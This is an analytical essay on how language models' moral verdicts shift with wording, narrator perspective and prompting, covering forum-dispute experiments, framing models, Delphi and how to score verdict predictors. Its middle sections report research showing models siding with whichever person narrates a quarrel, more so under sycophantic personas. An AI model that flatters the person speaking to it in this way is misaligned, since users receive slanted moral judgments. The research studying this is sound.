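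Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the task set-up affects verdicts more than the way the story is told. Their comparison doesn't support this, because they tested the set-up on a sample with equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts. GPT-4.1 had therefore blamed everyone or no one in half of those posts, and these verdicts flip most easily. If the flip rates for each verdict are right, rewriting the story would flip about 36% of the verdicts in such a sample, more than moving the instructions did. Those rates are probably too high, but repeat noise is probably higher in this sample too.

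The 55% for free-form advice needs a different interpretation, because the models mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions when they weren't told to judge. They gave no verdict in 21.0% of these replies, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Declining to blame someone doesn't contradict an earlier verdict, just as GPT-4o-mini could call pushing the man in Footbridge permissible without advising it. Some of the flips are also classification errors. On a test set of 59 replies, the model that inferred the verdicts agreed with each of two human readers only about half the time, although it was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

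The drop in blame still matters in practice, because a person could paste the same story into an app that gives verdicts and into an ordinary chatbot, and feel guilty after the first answer but reassured after the second.

Letting models reason before they answered made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three versions with instructions on 67.8% of posts, and on 69.2% with extended reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so on 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but those two models also differ in other ways.

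This result is less encouraging than Huang's, in which reasoning greatly reduced the bias toward the word "no". One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model pick the answer that matches its conclusion, but a messy quarrel supports several reasonable conclusions. Consistent with this, models were most likely to re-examine their reasoning on the posts where their verdicts were least stable.

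### Siding with whoever tells the story

All of these rewrites keep the narrator's side of the story. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the other person tells it. GPT-4o rewrote 1,591 posts, whose narrators the forum had judged not at fault, from the other person's point of view. Models then had to answer "YTA" ("you're the asshole") or "NTA" ("not the asshole") to both versions of each post.

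On average, the 11 models cleared both people in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Meta's Llama 8B. In one pair, a mother tells her daughter "you know nothing", the daughter refuses to help her, and each asks whether what she did was wrong. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared them both.

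The test has an advantage over comparing models with the forum's votes, because a model can disagree with the forum and still pass. For example, a model with different views about family duties can pass by blaming the daughter and clearing the mother, whichever of them tells the story. It fails only if it clears whoever is speaking.

But clearing both people isn't always inconsistent. In another pair, an aunt asks whether she was wrong not to give her niece money for graduation, and the niece asks whether she was wrong to feel disappointed. Both can be blameless, since the questions are about different things. A model that judged no one at fault would also have to answer "NTA" twice, because the test offers only two answers. A model biased toward that label would also answer "NTA" twice, much like the preferences for "no" and "(B)" in earlier experiments. It would help to know how often the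 models blamed both people.

Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though a substantial effect remained.

Stronger evidence that models side with the narrator comes from holding the posts fixed and changing the instructions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a test of an AI in four personas on 1,591 such pairs. The AI cleared both people in 19.42% of pairs with an "objective" persona, 24.64% with the baseline, 40.73% with a mildly sycophantic persona and 62.73% with a strongly sycophantic one. Poor rewrites can't explain these differences, because the AI judged the same posts in every persona.

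Cheng and colleagues also converted both versions to the third person, in case models were just being polite to the user. This lowered the rate from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 8B, and left it almost unchanged for Llama 70B. The rate probably changed so little because narrators choose which details to include, and those details stay the same when "I" becomes "she". Together with the tea example, this suggests that telling a favourable story helps a narrator more than insisting on their innocence does.

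### Which changes should alter a verdict

A useful predictor must sometimes change its verdict, because some changes to a story matter morally. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied changes that tend to shift people's verdicts. In one of their 302 dilemmas, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

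Sauter and Schirmer gave each version to 22 models 60 times, using three question formats and both option orders so that order effects would largely cancel out. Most of the changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that breaks a moral rule, such as killing the leader. The added benefits had the largest average effect.

People responded differently. In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, making the victims family or friends raised the share choosing to break the rule by 12.2 points. Vivid suffering raised it by 10.5 points, and the added benefits by 8.3. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the changes as people did. So a developer who checks a predictor against people's verdicts on one version of each case can't assume it will be right about another version.

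Sauter and Schirmer leave open whether models should be sensitive to context in these ways. In the hostage dilemma, the answer seems to depend on which detail is added. Preventing further crimes is an extra benefit, so adding it makes a different case, as does putting your family among the hostages, at least for anyone who thinks people owe more to their relatives. The screams add much less, since readers could already assume that hostages are terrified, so a shift there looks more like a framing effect. Sauter and Schirmer didn't test any morally irrelevant additions, so some of the shift may come from adding almost any text.

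For the forum posts too, the question is what a careful reader could learn about the quarrel from the change. Moving the instructions adds no information, so any flips beyond those seen when the same prompt is repeated are a fault in the model. Asking for an explanation first adds no facts either, but it may lead to a better-considered verdict. If so, a developer should use that version instead of averaging the two. A narrator's admission to having "reacted this way" before is evidence about the narrator and could reasonably change a verdict. Reports that friends took one side are weaker evidence, because the friends probably heard about the quarrel from the narrator.

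The change of narrator is the hardest to classify. People describing their own quarrels have a motive to leave out whatever makes them look bad, so a sensible reader trusts favourable facts a little less in a first-person account than in what looks like a neutral report. A model that followed this reasoning would assign the same person less blame when the story was in the third person.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a small shift in the opposite direction, at least when the two point-of-view rewrites are combined. The narrator went from blameless to blamed in 1,852 flips and from blamed to blameless in 1,254. A model that flattered the person speaking to it might produce this pattern. But the difference is only about 600 of roughly 23,500 verdicts, or 2.5 percentage points, while 24.3% of the verdicts flipped. Distrust of narrators and flattery should each push verdicts mainly in one direction,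 so neither explains most of those flips. The new wording and labels probably unsettled the verdicts without giving the models a reason to change them.

These results come from models that were current in early 2025 and from a single forum whose users mostly side with the narrator. Newer models may give more stable verdicts, and workplace disputes may produce different patterns. The bigger limitation for anyone building a verdict predictor is that van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't ask people to judge the rewritten posts. If people's verdicts also changed when "I" became "the main person", a model whose verdicts changed on the same posts would be predicting them correctly.

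## Whether unstable verdicts pick out indeterminate cases

In the forum experiment, models changed their verdict most often on quarrels where they had first blamed everyone or no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign that those quarrels are ambiguous. If they are right, a developer could find indeterminate cases with little effort by rewording each case several times and reporting "no settled answer" wherever the verdict keeps changing. But an easily swayed model would also keep changing its verdict on cases that do have a settled answer.

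### Close calls and strong pulls

Huang's response curve helps to separate these explanations:

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

As before, θ is the judge's stance, *m* is the frame's pull and *s* sets how gradually the answers change with the stance. A stance of 0 is a tie between the two options. The logistic function is σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

For a judge whose *m* and *s* are both 0.2, the two frames give σ(1) = 73% and σ(−1) = 27% on a tied case, where θ is 0, so the usual verdict reverses. On a case where θ is 0.8, they give σ(5) = 99% and σ(3) = 95%. The frame shifts the stance by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the stance is too far from the tie for the shift to reverse the usual verdict.

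The usual verdict reverses whenever θ lies between −*m* and *m*. For this judge, that happens only on fairly close calls. A judge with a pull of 0.6 would also reverse on a case where θ is 0.4, answering yes 99% of the time under one frame and 27% under the other. Unlike the near-tie, this case doesn't resemble indeterminacy, because the judge favours one option and the frame overrides that preference.

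The two percentages don't show which kind of reversal has occurred. If θ, *m* and *s* were all ten times smaller, at 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02, the percentages would still be 99% and 27%, but the case would be nearly a tie. So a researcher needs a separate measure of the stance, such as Huang's acceptability ratings.

### What a small framing effect can hide

Some of the models that Huang tested showed almost no framing effect on average. The fitted curves suggest three different reasons for this:

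- GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning turned off, was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where any pull should have been easy to see. Its estimated pull toward a word was only −0.03, so it seems to be robust. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.09, however, which leaves room for a modest pull.
- Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas, so its answers had little room to move. The fit attributes its flat average to two opposing pulls, one toward "no" and one toward the first-listed option. On a tied case, the pull toward "no" alone would move its answers between 77% and 23%.
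- Claude Opus 5, at its maximum reasoning setting, switched so abruptly from one answer to the other that the data barely constrain its pull.

A developer who looked only at the averages would call all three models stable, although only the first has earned it.

A near-tie doesn't guarantee a reversal either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was close to a tie on all 18 dilemmas, and GPT-5.4-mini was close on nearly all of them, but the pull toward the word "no" averaged 0.70 for Claude and only 0.03 for GPT-5.4-mini. A near-tie makes a reversal easy, but a reversal also requires a bias in the judge, such as a pull toward one answer word.

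How settled a judge looks also depends heavily on *s*, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 in these fits even though every model ran at the same randomness setting. With no pull and *s* at 0.03, a judge whose stance is 0.1 gives the same answer 97% of the time. With no pull and *s* at 0.95, a judge whose stance is 0.8 does so only 70% of the time. A judge can therefore look more settled on a close call than another judge does on a clear case. In two open models that Huang studied separately, turning reasoning on roughly halved *s* on the same dilemmas.

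The curve simplifies by assuming that a frame pulls equally hard on every dilemma. It explains how instability can arise, but it does not predict well which cases will be unstable. In Huang's test on new dilemmas, its predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the actual pulls, at 0.20 for the answer word and 0.39 for its position.

### Cases that divide people

If ambiguous cases make verdicts unstable, models should be least stable on the cases that people disagree about. But people can disagree without hesitating. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) gives an example from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the minority who cleared the narrator were surer of their verdict than the majority who blamed them. An even split can mean that everyone finds a case hard, or that two confident camps disagree. Disagreement and hesitation do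 sometimes go together, since participants in the kidney experiments changed their answers most on comparisons that divided the group.

Models seem to be different. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum and rewrote them to hide their source. They asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then compared the shares of model and human verdicts that found the conduct acceptable. The shares were close when at least 90% of people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models' shares differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on average. If people split evenly, a gap of that size means the model gives one verdict about 84% of the time. Asking such a model repeatedly would make a divisive case look fairly settled.

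The Rwanda dilemma in Huang's data is a more extreme example. About 40% of people in the human responses included for comparison chose the sacrifice, which is fairly close to an even split. Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99 and GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, had one of −0.99, so both models were about as far from a tie as possible, in opposite directions.

How much verdicts vary also depends on the model and the kind of rewrite. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that DeepSeek V3's repeated verdicts on 200 forum posts were nearly four times as spread out as GPT-4.1's on the same posts (average normalised entropy of 0.157 versus 0.043). Verdicts that blamed only the narrator flipped 42.3% of the time when the point of view changed, but about 9% after surface edits or persuasion cues. Ambiguity in the quarrels can't explain either difference, because the quarrels were the same.

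Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 32 open models on the trolley problem. Confidence varied more between models than within the moral dimensions tested, which suggests that it depends mostly on a model's architecture and training. Switching off random parts of each network while it was answering made the models less certain and brought their verdicts closer to people's. This would be surprising if the models' original confidence had measured how clear each case was.

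Disagreement *between* models may be a better guide to indeterminacy. Russo and colleagues matched people most closely by pooling verdicts from several models, although the pooled verdicts were still off by about 0.3 on the most divided dilemmas. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text annotation in general, reports that models disagree with each other much more about texts that divide human annotators. Ambiguity in those texts is a natural explanation, since one model's quirks shouldn't make other models disagree about the same texts that people disagree about.

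Evidence from law suggests the same, but less strongly than it first appears to. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. The five questions on which the annotators agreed most were also the five on which models agreed most with the annotators. This is partly a result of arithmetic, because a model can agree with at most two annotators when they split two to one. Models were therefore bound to score worse on questions that divided the annotators.

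A developer could also let a model say that it is unsure. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) finds that people often decline to choose when a kidney comparison is closely balanced, but models very rarely do. Caution in ordinary advice isn't a reliable sign of doubt either. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' relationship advice with the top comments on posts where many commenters urged the person to leave. The gap between people and models was 0.17 on posts where at least 50% of comments urged leaving, and 0.34 where at least 80% did. The gap will grow in this way if models hardly ever tell anyone to leave, so their caution apparently had little to do with how clear the situation seemed to people.

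All of these comparisons use human disagreement as the standard. But people also disagree about many questions that have answers, so a model's uncertainty could match human disagreement perfectly without indicating which cases are indeterminate.

### Where blue turns into green

Colour words allow a cleaner test than moral words because most people accept that some shades are borderline between blue and green, and an experimenter can change the shade in tiny steps. If the order in which shades are shown affects verdicts on borderline shades in a distinctive way, researchers could look for the same pattern in moral verdicts.

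Raffman (2017) discusses evidence of hysteresis from such an experiment in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*. Participants could call each patch blue, green or borderline (University of Toronto Mississauga, *Out of the blue*), but they still tended to stay with the category they were already using. Only the order changed, while the patches and lighting stayed the same. Raffman suggests that people may need order effects like this to apply vague words to something that varies continuously.

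Other researchers found the opposite pattern. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, people judged squares between green and blue or between yellow and orange, and tended to leave the first category early instead of late. Hampton, Estes and Simmons, in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization*, also found contrast when people saw colours in pairs, meaning that people's categorization of one colour shifted away from the category of the other. This happened only when the second colour was relevant to the task, and also with pictures of everyday things, so the way colours look side by side can't fully explain it.

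*Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use* adds that people stop applying a vague word at different points around the borderline, and that their verdict on a borderline item depends on whether it looks more like the clear positives or the clear negatives in the series. Together, the experiments support the idea that borderline verdicts are easy to move. But order can push them either way, so there is no single pattern to look for in moral verdicts.

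Moral philosophers could still run a similar experiment by asking one group whether it is permissible to kill one person to save two, then three, and so on up to a billion, and asking another group the same questions in reverse order. The trolley experiments compare two different cases instead of moving along a graded series. If the number at which people switched verdicts depended on the order, while their verdicts at both ends stayed the same, that would be good evidence of a borderline region in how people use the word "permissible".

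Unstable verdicts about a range of cases would not show that those cases lack a correct answer. If people had to sort lines by eye into those longer than 10 centimetres and those that aren't, their answers about lines of 9.9 or 10.1 centimetres would probably depend on which lines they had just seen. Measuring each line with a ruler would still show which answer was correct.

### Making verdicts steadier without changing the cases

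Stability might still be a sign that a case *does* have a settled answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* provides a good test of this, using Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, and moral scenarios from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Some of the scenarios were designed to be highly ambiguous and others to be clear.

Before any extra training, reversing the answer options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of the ambiguous scenarios and 1.2% of the clear ones, or about 97 of 680 and 7 of 587. A reversal therefore raises the chance that a scenario is ambiguous from 54% to 93%, so instability is evidence of ambiguity, at least for this model and this change of frame. But the absence of a reversal lowers the chance only from 54% to 50%, so a stable verdict is very weak evidence that a scenario is clear.

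The researchers then trained the model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*, using its own preferences between the arguments as the reward. Reversals fell to 6.6% on the ambiguous scenarios and 0.7% on the clear ones. If reversals measured indeterminacy, this training would have removed more than half of it without changing the scenarios.

The training also didn't make the model's verdicts steadier in other frames. On pairs of forum posts that tell the same quarrel from opposite sides, the model sided with both narrators 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after. Swapping the order of two arguments changed which one it judged better 29.9% of the time before training and 38.5% after. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable, where the test counts one answer as correct, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The trained model recognised slightly more of the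 ambiguous scenarios as ambiguous, 19.1% compared with 16.0%, so the training did not simply stop it from noticing ambiguity.

Adding four randomly chosen examples to the prompt, without any further training, was enough to disrupt the test. Reversals fell to 4.3% on the ambiguous scenarios but rose to 4.4% on the clear ones, so a reversal no longer indicated which kind of scenario it came from. The model also classified 103 of the 587 clear scenarios (about 18%) as irresolvable, up from 5 scenarios without the examples. It correctly classified 30.3% of the ambiguous scenarios, so asking it directly still gave some information, but its answer was much weaker evidence than without the examples.

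The comparisons of arguments help show how much instability comes from close cases and how much from a weak judge. The researchers gave 15,000 pairs of arguments to the small model before its training and to a larger model with 31 billion parameters. They grouped the pairs by how strongly people preferred one argument over the other.

| Judge | Choice changes with order when people barely have a preference | Choice changes with order when people have a strong preference |
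|---|---|---|
| Small model | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Larger model | 16.6% | 2.6% |

Both models became 12 to 14 percentage points steadier as people's preferences became stronger. But the small model was still unsteady where people had a clear favourite, which the researchers attribute to its limited capacity. A developer who used the small model to find close calls would also collect many easy comparisons.

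Consistent choices weren't necessarily informative either. When people barely preferred one argument over the other and a model picked the same argument in both orders, the small model matched people's preference only 55% of the time and the larger one 57%. These were judgments of argument quality, so the exact figures may not apply to moral verdicts, but a model can be consistent about a near-tie without having found much reason to prefer either side.

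### Telling the explanations apart

A developer can learn more by combining three tests: repeating the question, reframing it, and adding relevant information about the case. The table shows what to expect if only one explanation applies, though in real cases several often will.

| Explanation | Same question again | New frame | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat noise | Verdicts vary without a pattern | They vary no more than under repetition | The variation continues unless the information makes the case easier |
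| Frame pull | Verdicts can be steady within each frame | They shift in a consistent direction, even on cases far from a tie | The shift remains unless the information corrects what the frame suggested |
| Near-tie | Verdicts vary, unless the judge is very decisive | Even a weak pull can reverse them | A modest new reason settles them |
| Ignorance of the answer | Verdicts may vary, or the judge may keep making the same guess | The frame can easily tip a guess | Verdicts settle if the information reveals the answer |
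| Indeterminacy | Verdicts may vary, or habit may keep them steady | The frame can easily tip a choice | Verdicts have no correct answer to settle on |

A developer can distinguish noise from the effect of framing by both repeating and reframing a case, then looking at the share of each verdict as well as the flip rate. A separate rating of the options helps to show whether the judge regards the case as close. This doesn't establish that the case is indeterminate, because a careless person may think two options are evenly balanced after overlooking a decisive reason for one of them.

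Telling a near-tie from indeterminacy is harder. Chang's test of improving one option slightly could help in principle, since saving 201 people instead of 200 should break an exact tie but might not settle an indeterminate comparison. In practice, the effect could be too small to detect easily. If the extra life moves the average stance from 0 to 0.02 and *s* is 0.2, the share choosing the safe programme rises from 50% to 52.5%. An experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that rise.

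Adding information can reveal some kinds of ignorance, such as not knowing the usual survival rate of a risky operation. But if verdicts remain unstable, people may still lack a relevant fact that nobody thought to include.

No behavioural test can distinguish a question with no determinate answer from one whose answer nobody can discover. Epistemicists think that every borderline case has an undiscoverable answer. If they are right, people and models could still give the same verdicts as they would if there were no answer, under repetition, under every frame and after any amount of discoverable information. Anyone who claims that the disease problem is indeterminate therefore has to argue from the problem itself, for instance by showing that morality doesn't require any particular attitude to risk.

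## Whether the output is meant to predict people or advise them

A pollster who wants to know how voters will answer the disease problem and an official who has to choose a programme could send a verdict predictor the same text. The pollster needs the output to reflect any mistakes the wording leads voters into, while the official needs advice free of those mistakes, so an output that suits one can mislead the other.

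### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters often score probabilities with *log loss*. If a predictor assigned probability *q* to the answer a person then gave, its loss for that answer is −log₂ *q* bits. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 100%, 1 bit for 50% and 2 bits for 25%. The loss has no upper limit, so a predictor that was certain of the wrong answer gets an infinite loss, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

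If a share *p* of people choose the safe programme and the predictor gives that choice probability *q*, the expected loss per answer is

−*p* log₂ *q* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*)

This is lowest only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), its main benefit is that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

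Suppose half of respondents read the "saved" wording, the other half read the "die" wording, and both groups choose as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. The table gives the expected loss for three predictors.

| Probability given to the safe programme | Loss on "saved" readers | Loss on "die" readers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% for everyone | 1.041 bits | 0.954 bits | 0.997 bits |
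| 72% for "saved", 22% for "die" | 0.855 bits | 0.760 bits | 0.808 bits |
| The same two figures, the wrong way round | 1.673 bits | 1.537 bits | 1.605 bits |

Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of exactly 1 bit per answer, and always predicting 47% is barely better, so it provides almost no useful information about individual answers. Using the frame reduces the loss by 0.19 bits per answer. After 100 answers, the predictor that uses the frame will typically have given the actual results about 500,000 times the probability that the 47% predictor did.

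The second predictor also guesses correctly more often, 75% of the time compared with 53%. But a predictor that gave 51% for "saved" and 49% for "die" would be correct just as often, although its probabilities are badly wrong. Log loss distinguishes the two, because the 51/49 predictor has an average loss of 0.986 bits.

The advantage depends on knowing which wording people will see. A predictor that mistook one frame for the other more than about 24% of the time, and still reported 72% or 22%, would do worse than one that always reported 47%. When the frame is uncertain, it is better to weight the two figures by the probability of each frame. If a pollster thinks there is an 80% chance that the survey will use "saved", the best forecast is 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 22% = 62%.

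Log loss doesn't measure how well a number describes what people think with the framing removed. Goldin and Reck's method gives 44% for consistent choosers, which has a log loss of 1.000 bits, no better than a coin toss. This doesn't count against the 44%, because it wasn't meant to forecast everyone's answers.

Log loss can't score a report of "no settled answer" because, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains, the classical scoring rules assume that a forecaster's belief is a single probability distribution. A developer could convert the report to 50%, but the loss would then be 1 bit every time, even on a case where 95% of people agree under each wording. A predictor meant only to minimize log loss should therefore never report "no settled answer".

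### Delphi

The best-known verdict predictor is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their collaborators released in 2021. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict. The verdict was "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing one to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing one to please a child.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgments of US participants. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated, white American crowdworkers, and report that its answers to unseen examples matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. That figure shows little about cases that divide people, because three crowdworkers decided whether each answer was plausible and the majority view counted. If people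 were evenly split on a case, "it's okay" and "it's wrong" might both have passed.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a system like Delphi can't merely describe people's morality, because a sentence such as "it's wrong" is guidance on how to act, whatever the developers intended. They note that Delphi's public demo carried the disclaimer "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans". They consider any model that generates moral judgments unsafe, however accurate it is.

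Talat and colleagues' argument is persuasive about Delphi's short verdicts. It is weaker against an output like "72% of American students chose this programme when they read about lives saved", which describes students' choices without answering the moral question. They concede that a good sample of judgments could help researchers describe a population's views. They also presume that developers train such models by minimising log loss on pairs of a text and a judgment. If so, the model learns the probability of a verdict given the text, including its frame. A pollster would want that probability, but Delphi's demo showed users only a verdict.

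The difference between predicting people's views and advising them is clearest when those views are prejudiced. Talat and colleagues point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. A system meant to forecast opinion there has to predict those views, but a system meant to give advice shouldn't repeat them.

Jiang and colleagues found the same conflict when they tested whether Delphi would affirm human rights for 213 groups of people. It failed to affirm 1.3% of 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". When they changed "have" to "should have", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. The wording with "have" can be read as a description of the world, while the wording with "should have" is plainly a moral claim. Someone asking for advice usually wants to know whether the moral claim is right.

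They then built a hybrid version that is closer to an adviser. It collects Delphi's judgments on a situation, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, adds judgments from rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that best reconciles them. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on strongly charged situations that users of the demo had submitted, and fell by 2.0% on the ordinary test examples. The rules may explain part of both changes, but removing inconsistencies that people really have should also slightly reduce predictive accuracy. When a user doesn't need a single verdict, the hybrid can also output its whole network of conflicting judgments.

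Jiang and colleagues now write that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and that the public should debate whether a better successor should give advice. They concede much of what their critics said about advice but still maintain that predicting people's judgments is worthwhile.

### Turning opinions into advice

The sensitivity to wording that saves a forecaster 0.19 bits is a defect in an adviser, because the person asking chooses the wording and can steer the answer. An official who already leans toward the gamble may, in good faith, describe the safe programme in terms of deaths and then take the answer as independent support for the gamble.

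A single estimate prevents this, but it may match a view that hardly anyone holds. Suppose that people rate an act from 1 (very good) to 7 (very bad), with 4 as neutral. Under one wording 90% rate it 2, under another 90% rate it 6, and the rest always choose 4. The average across both wordings is 4, so an adviser that relied on it would call the act morally neutral, a view that only 10% of people hold.

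People trust averages partly because averages work well elsewhere. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the mean of their guesses was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues reply that moral judgments can't be checked against anything like a true weight, so nobody can tell whether their average is close to correct. Other people's judgments can still be evidence. Talat and colleagues call discrimination against Roma people unethical even where most people support it, so they too think a majority can be mistaken. The errors in guesses about the ox roughly cancelled, but there is no reason to expect the same of errors caused by a shared prejudice or a single word.

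Averaging can also produce inconsistent group views even when each member's views are consistent. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise this problem in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), citing work by Christian List and Philip Pettit. Suppose Ann thinks that the worker's death in Switch is a side effect, and that causing one death as a side effect of saving five is permissible, so she approves of pulling the switch. Ben agrees that the death is a side effect but rejects the principle. Cal accepts the principle but thinks the death isn't a side effect. Ben and Cal therefore disapprove. Two of the three accept each premise, but only Ann accepts the conclusion. An adviser that followed the majority on every question would accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

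### When "no settled answer" is useful

A report that a case has no settled answer is most useful to someone who can do more than choose between the two options. A hospital committee with a month to write a policy could consult the patients the policy would affect, or adopt a rule it can revise later. The report can also help an official who has to choose between two programmes, provided it means that neither choice would be a mistake. The official can then stop looking for a decisive argument and choose on other grounds, such as which programme staff could start sooner.

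If the official must decide tonight, the same report does not answer the question if it stops there. Missing the deadline would mean running neither programme, which is worse than running either. So the report should also include what is settled. For example, Bernheim and Rangel's rule can leave the safe programme and the gamble unranked while placing both above a programme that saves only 100 people.

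Saying "it's up to you" also differs from saying there is no settled answer. Delphi could label an act "discretionary", meaning that the individual may decide. That label is a definite verdict because it implies that the act is permissible.

Developers have an incentive to let a predictor decline too often, since it can't be wrong when it gives no verdict. One safeguard is to include clear cases in the test and subtract points for declining. If a wrong verdict loses 1 point and declining loses 0.3, the predictor scores best by answering whenever its verdict is more than 70% likely to be correct. The small Gemma model that classified 18% of clear scenarios as irresolvable after seeing four examples would lose points under this rule. The penalty can't show whether a model is right to decline on hard cases, because those have no answer key.

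### Testing the reasons behind a verdict

An adviser could match the majority on every familiar case and still be untrustworthy on a new one. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Iason Gabriel, Julia Haas, William Isaac and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argue that models which advise people need *moral competence* as well as *moral performance*, according to Minty (2026) in *Minty's Week in AI*. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it reaches them because of the considerations that matter morally, rather than by luck or imitation.

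Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site. Researchers should use unfamiliar cases, because models' training data already includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. They should then change one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when the party is mentioned, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. Researchers should also vary the wording and answer format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

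Tests of whether a model's verdicts stay the same under morally irrelevant changes, such as wording or order, are suitable for advisers but not for forecasters. If people judged lies more harshly on Mondays, an accurate forecaster would predict harsher verdicts on Mondays and fail such a test. An adviser that gave the same verdict whether a question said "saved" or "die" would pass, but it would predict human judgments with a worse log loss than a model that reproduced the framing effect. A developer who reports one overall score for both jobs will penalise a model for doing one of them well.

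The tests also require someone to decide beforehand which details are relevant. That is easy for days of the week but much harder for a change from "you" to "John". May and his co-authors accept that moral norms vary between cultures, and think tests may need to be culturally specific.

Most published evaluations test less than this. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral abilities. All but one test the models' verdicts, and 52 compare them with a reference answer, such as crowdworkers' judgments. Only 33 require models to justify their verdicts, and none checks whether the stated justification produced the verdict. Only three test whether a model can recognize that it needs more information, which a good adviser would often notice first.

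Because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues would replace the single correct answer with a standard of *reasonableness*. A reasonable adviser gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. In the disease problem, an adviser could probably recommend either programme and meet this standard. It would fail if it recommended the safe programme under one wording and the gamble under the other without being able to explain the change.

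Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable under the standard. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes his group's version as requiring verdicts that are well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. Where prejudice is socially acceptable, the second requirement offers little protection against prejudiced verdicts, so that protection has to come mostly from the quality of the reasons.

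Models have become good at producing reasons. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored models' moral reasoning against criteria that philosophers had written for each case, and Lazar puts the best results at around 60–70%. His group then asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had, and performance rose to as much as 89%. He concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is either solved or solvable.

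Making judgments consistent with each other is harder. In another experiment, Lazar and his collaborators wrote seven versions of a statement, each describing a better outcome than the last, and had models choose between each version and other statements. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test. Lazar also observes that models can easily produce a justification for any side of a problem. An adviser could therefore defend opposite choices equally well under the "saved" and "die" wordings, so tests of reasoning also need to include reworded cases.

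### Three reports on one trolley case

Suppose researchers ask people whether it is permissible to pull the switch in Switch. With invented figures, the three outputs might read:

- **Single estimate:** Averaged over two wordings, 60% of people call pulling the switch permissible.
- **Separate answers:** 80% call it permissible when the text describes saving the five, and 40% when it describes killing the one.
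- **No settled answer:** The five lives count in favour of pulling the switch and the killing counts against it, but nothing determines which matters more. Neither verdict is correct.

The third report makes a claim that the percentages can't establish, so assume that someone has given a good independent argument for it.

| Output | Forecaster | Adviser | Automated decision system |
|---|---|---|---|
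| Single estimate | Can predict a survey that uses both wordings equally | Can describe overall opinion, but has no reasons to offer | Can compare 60% with a threshold |
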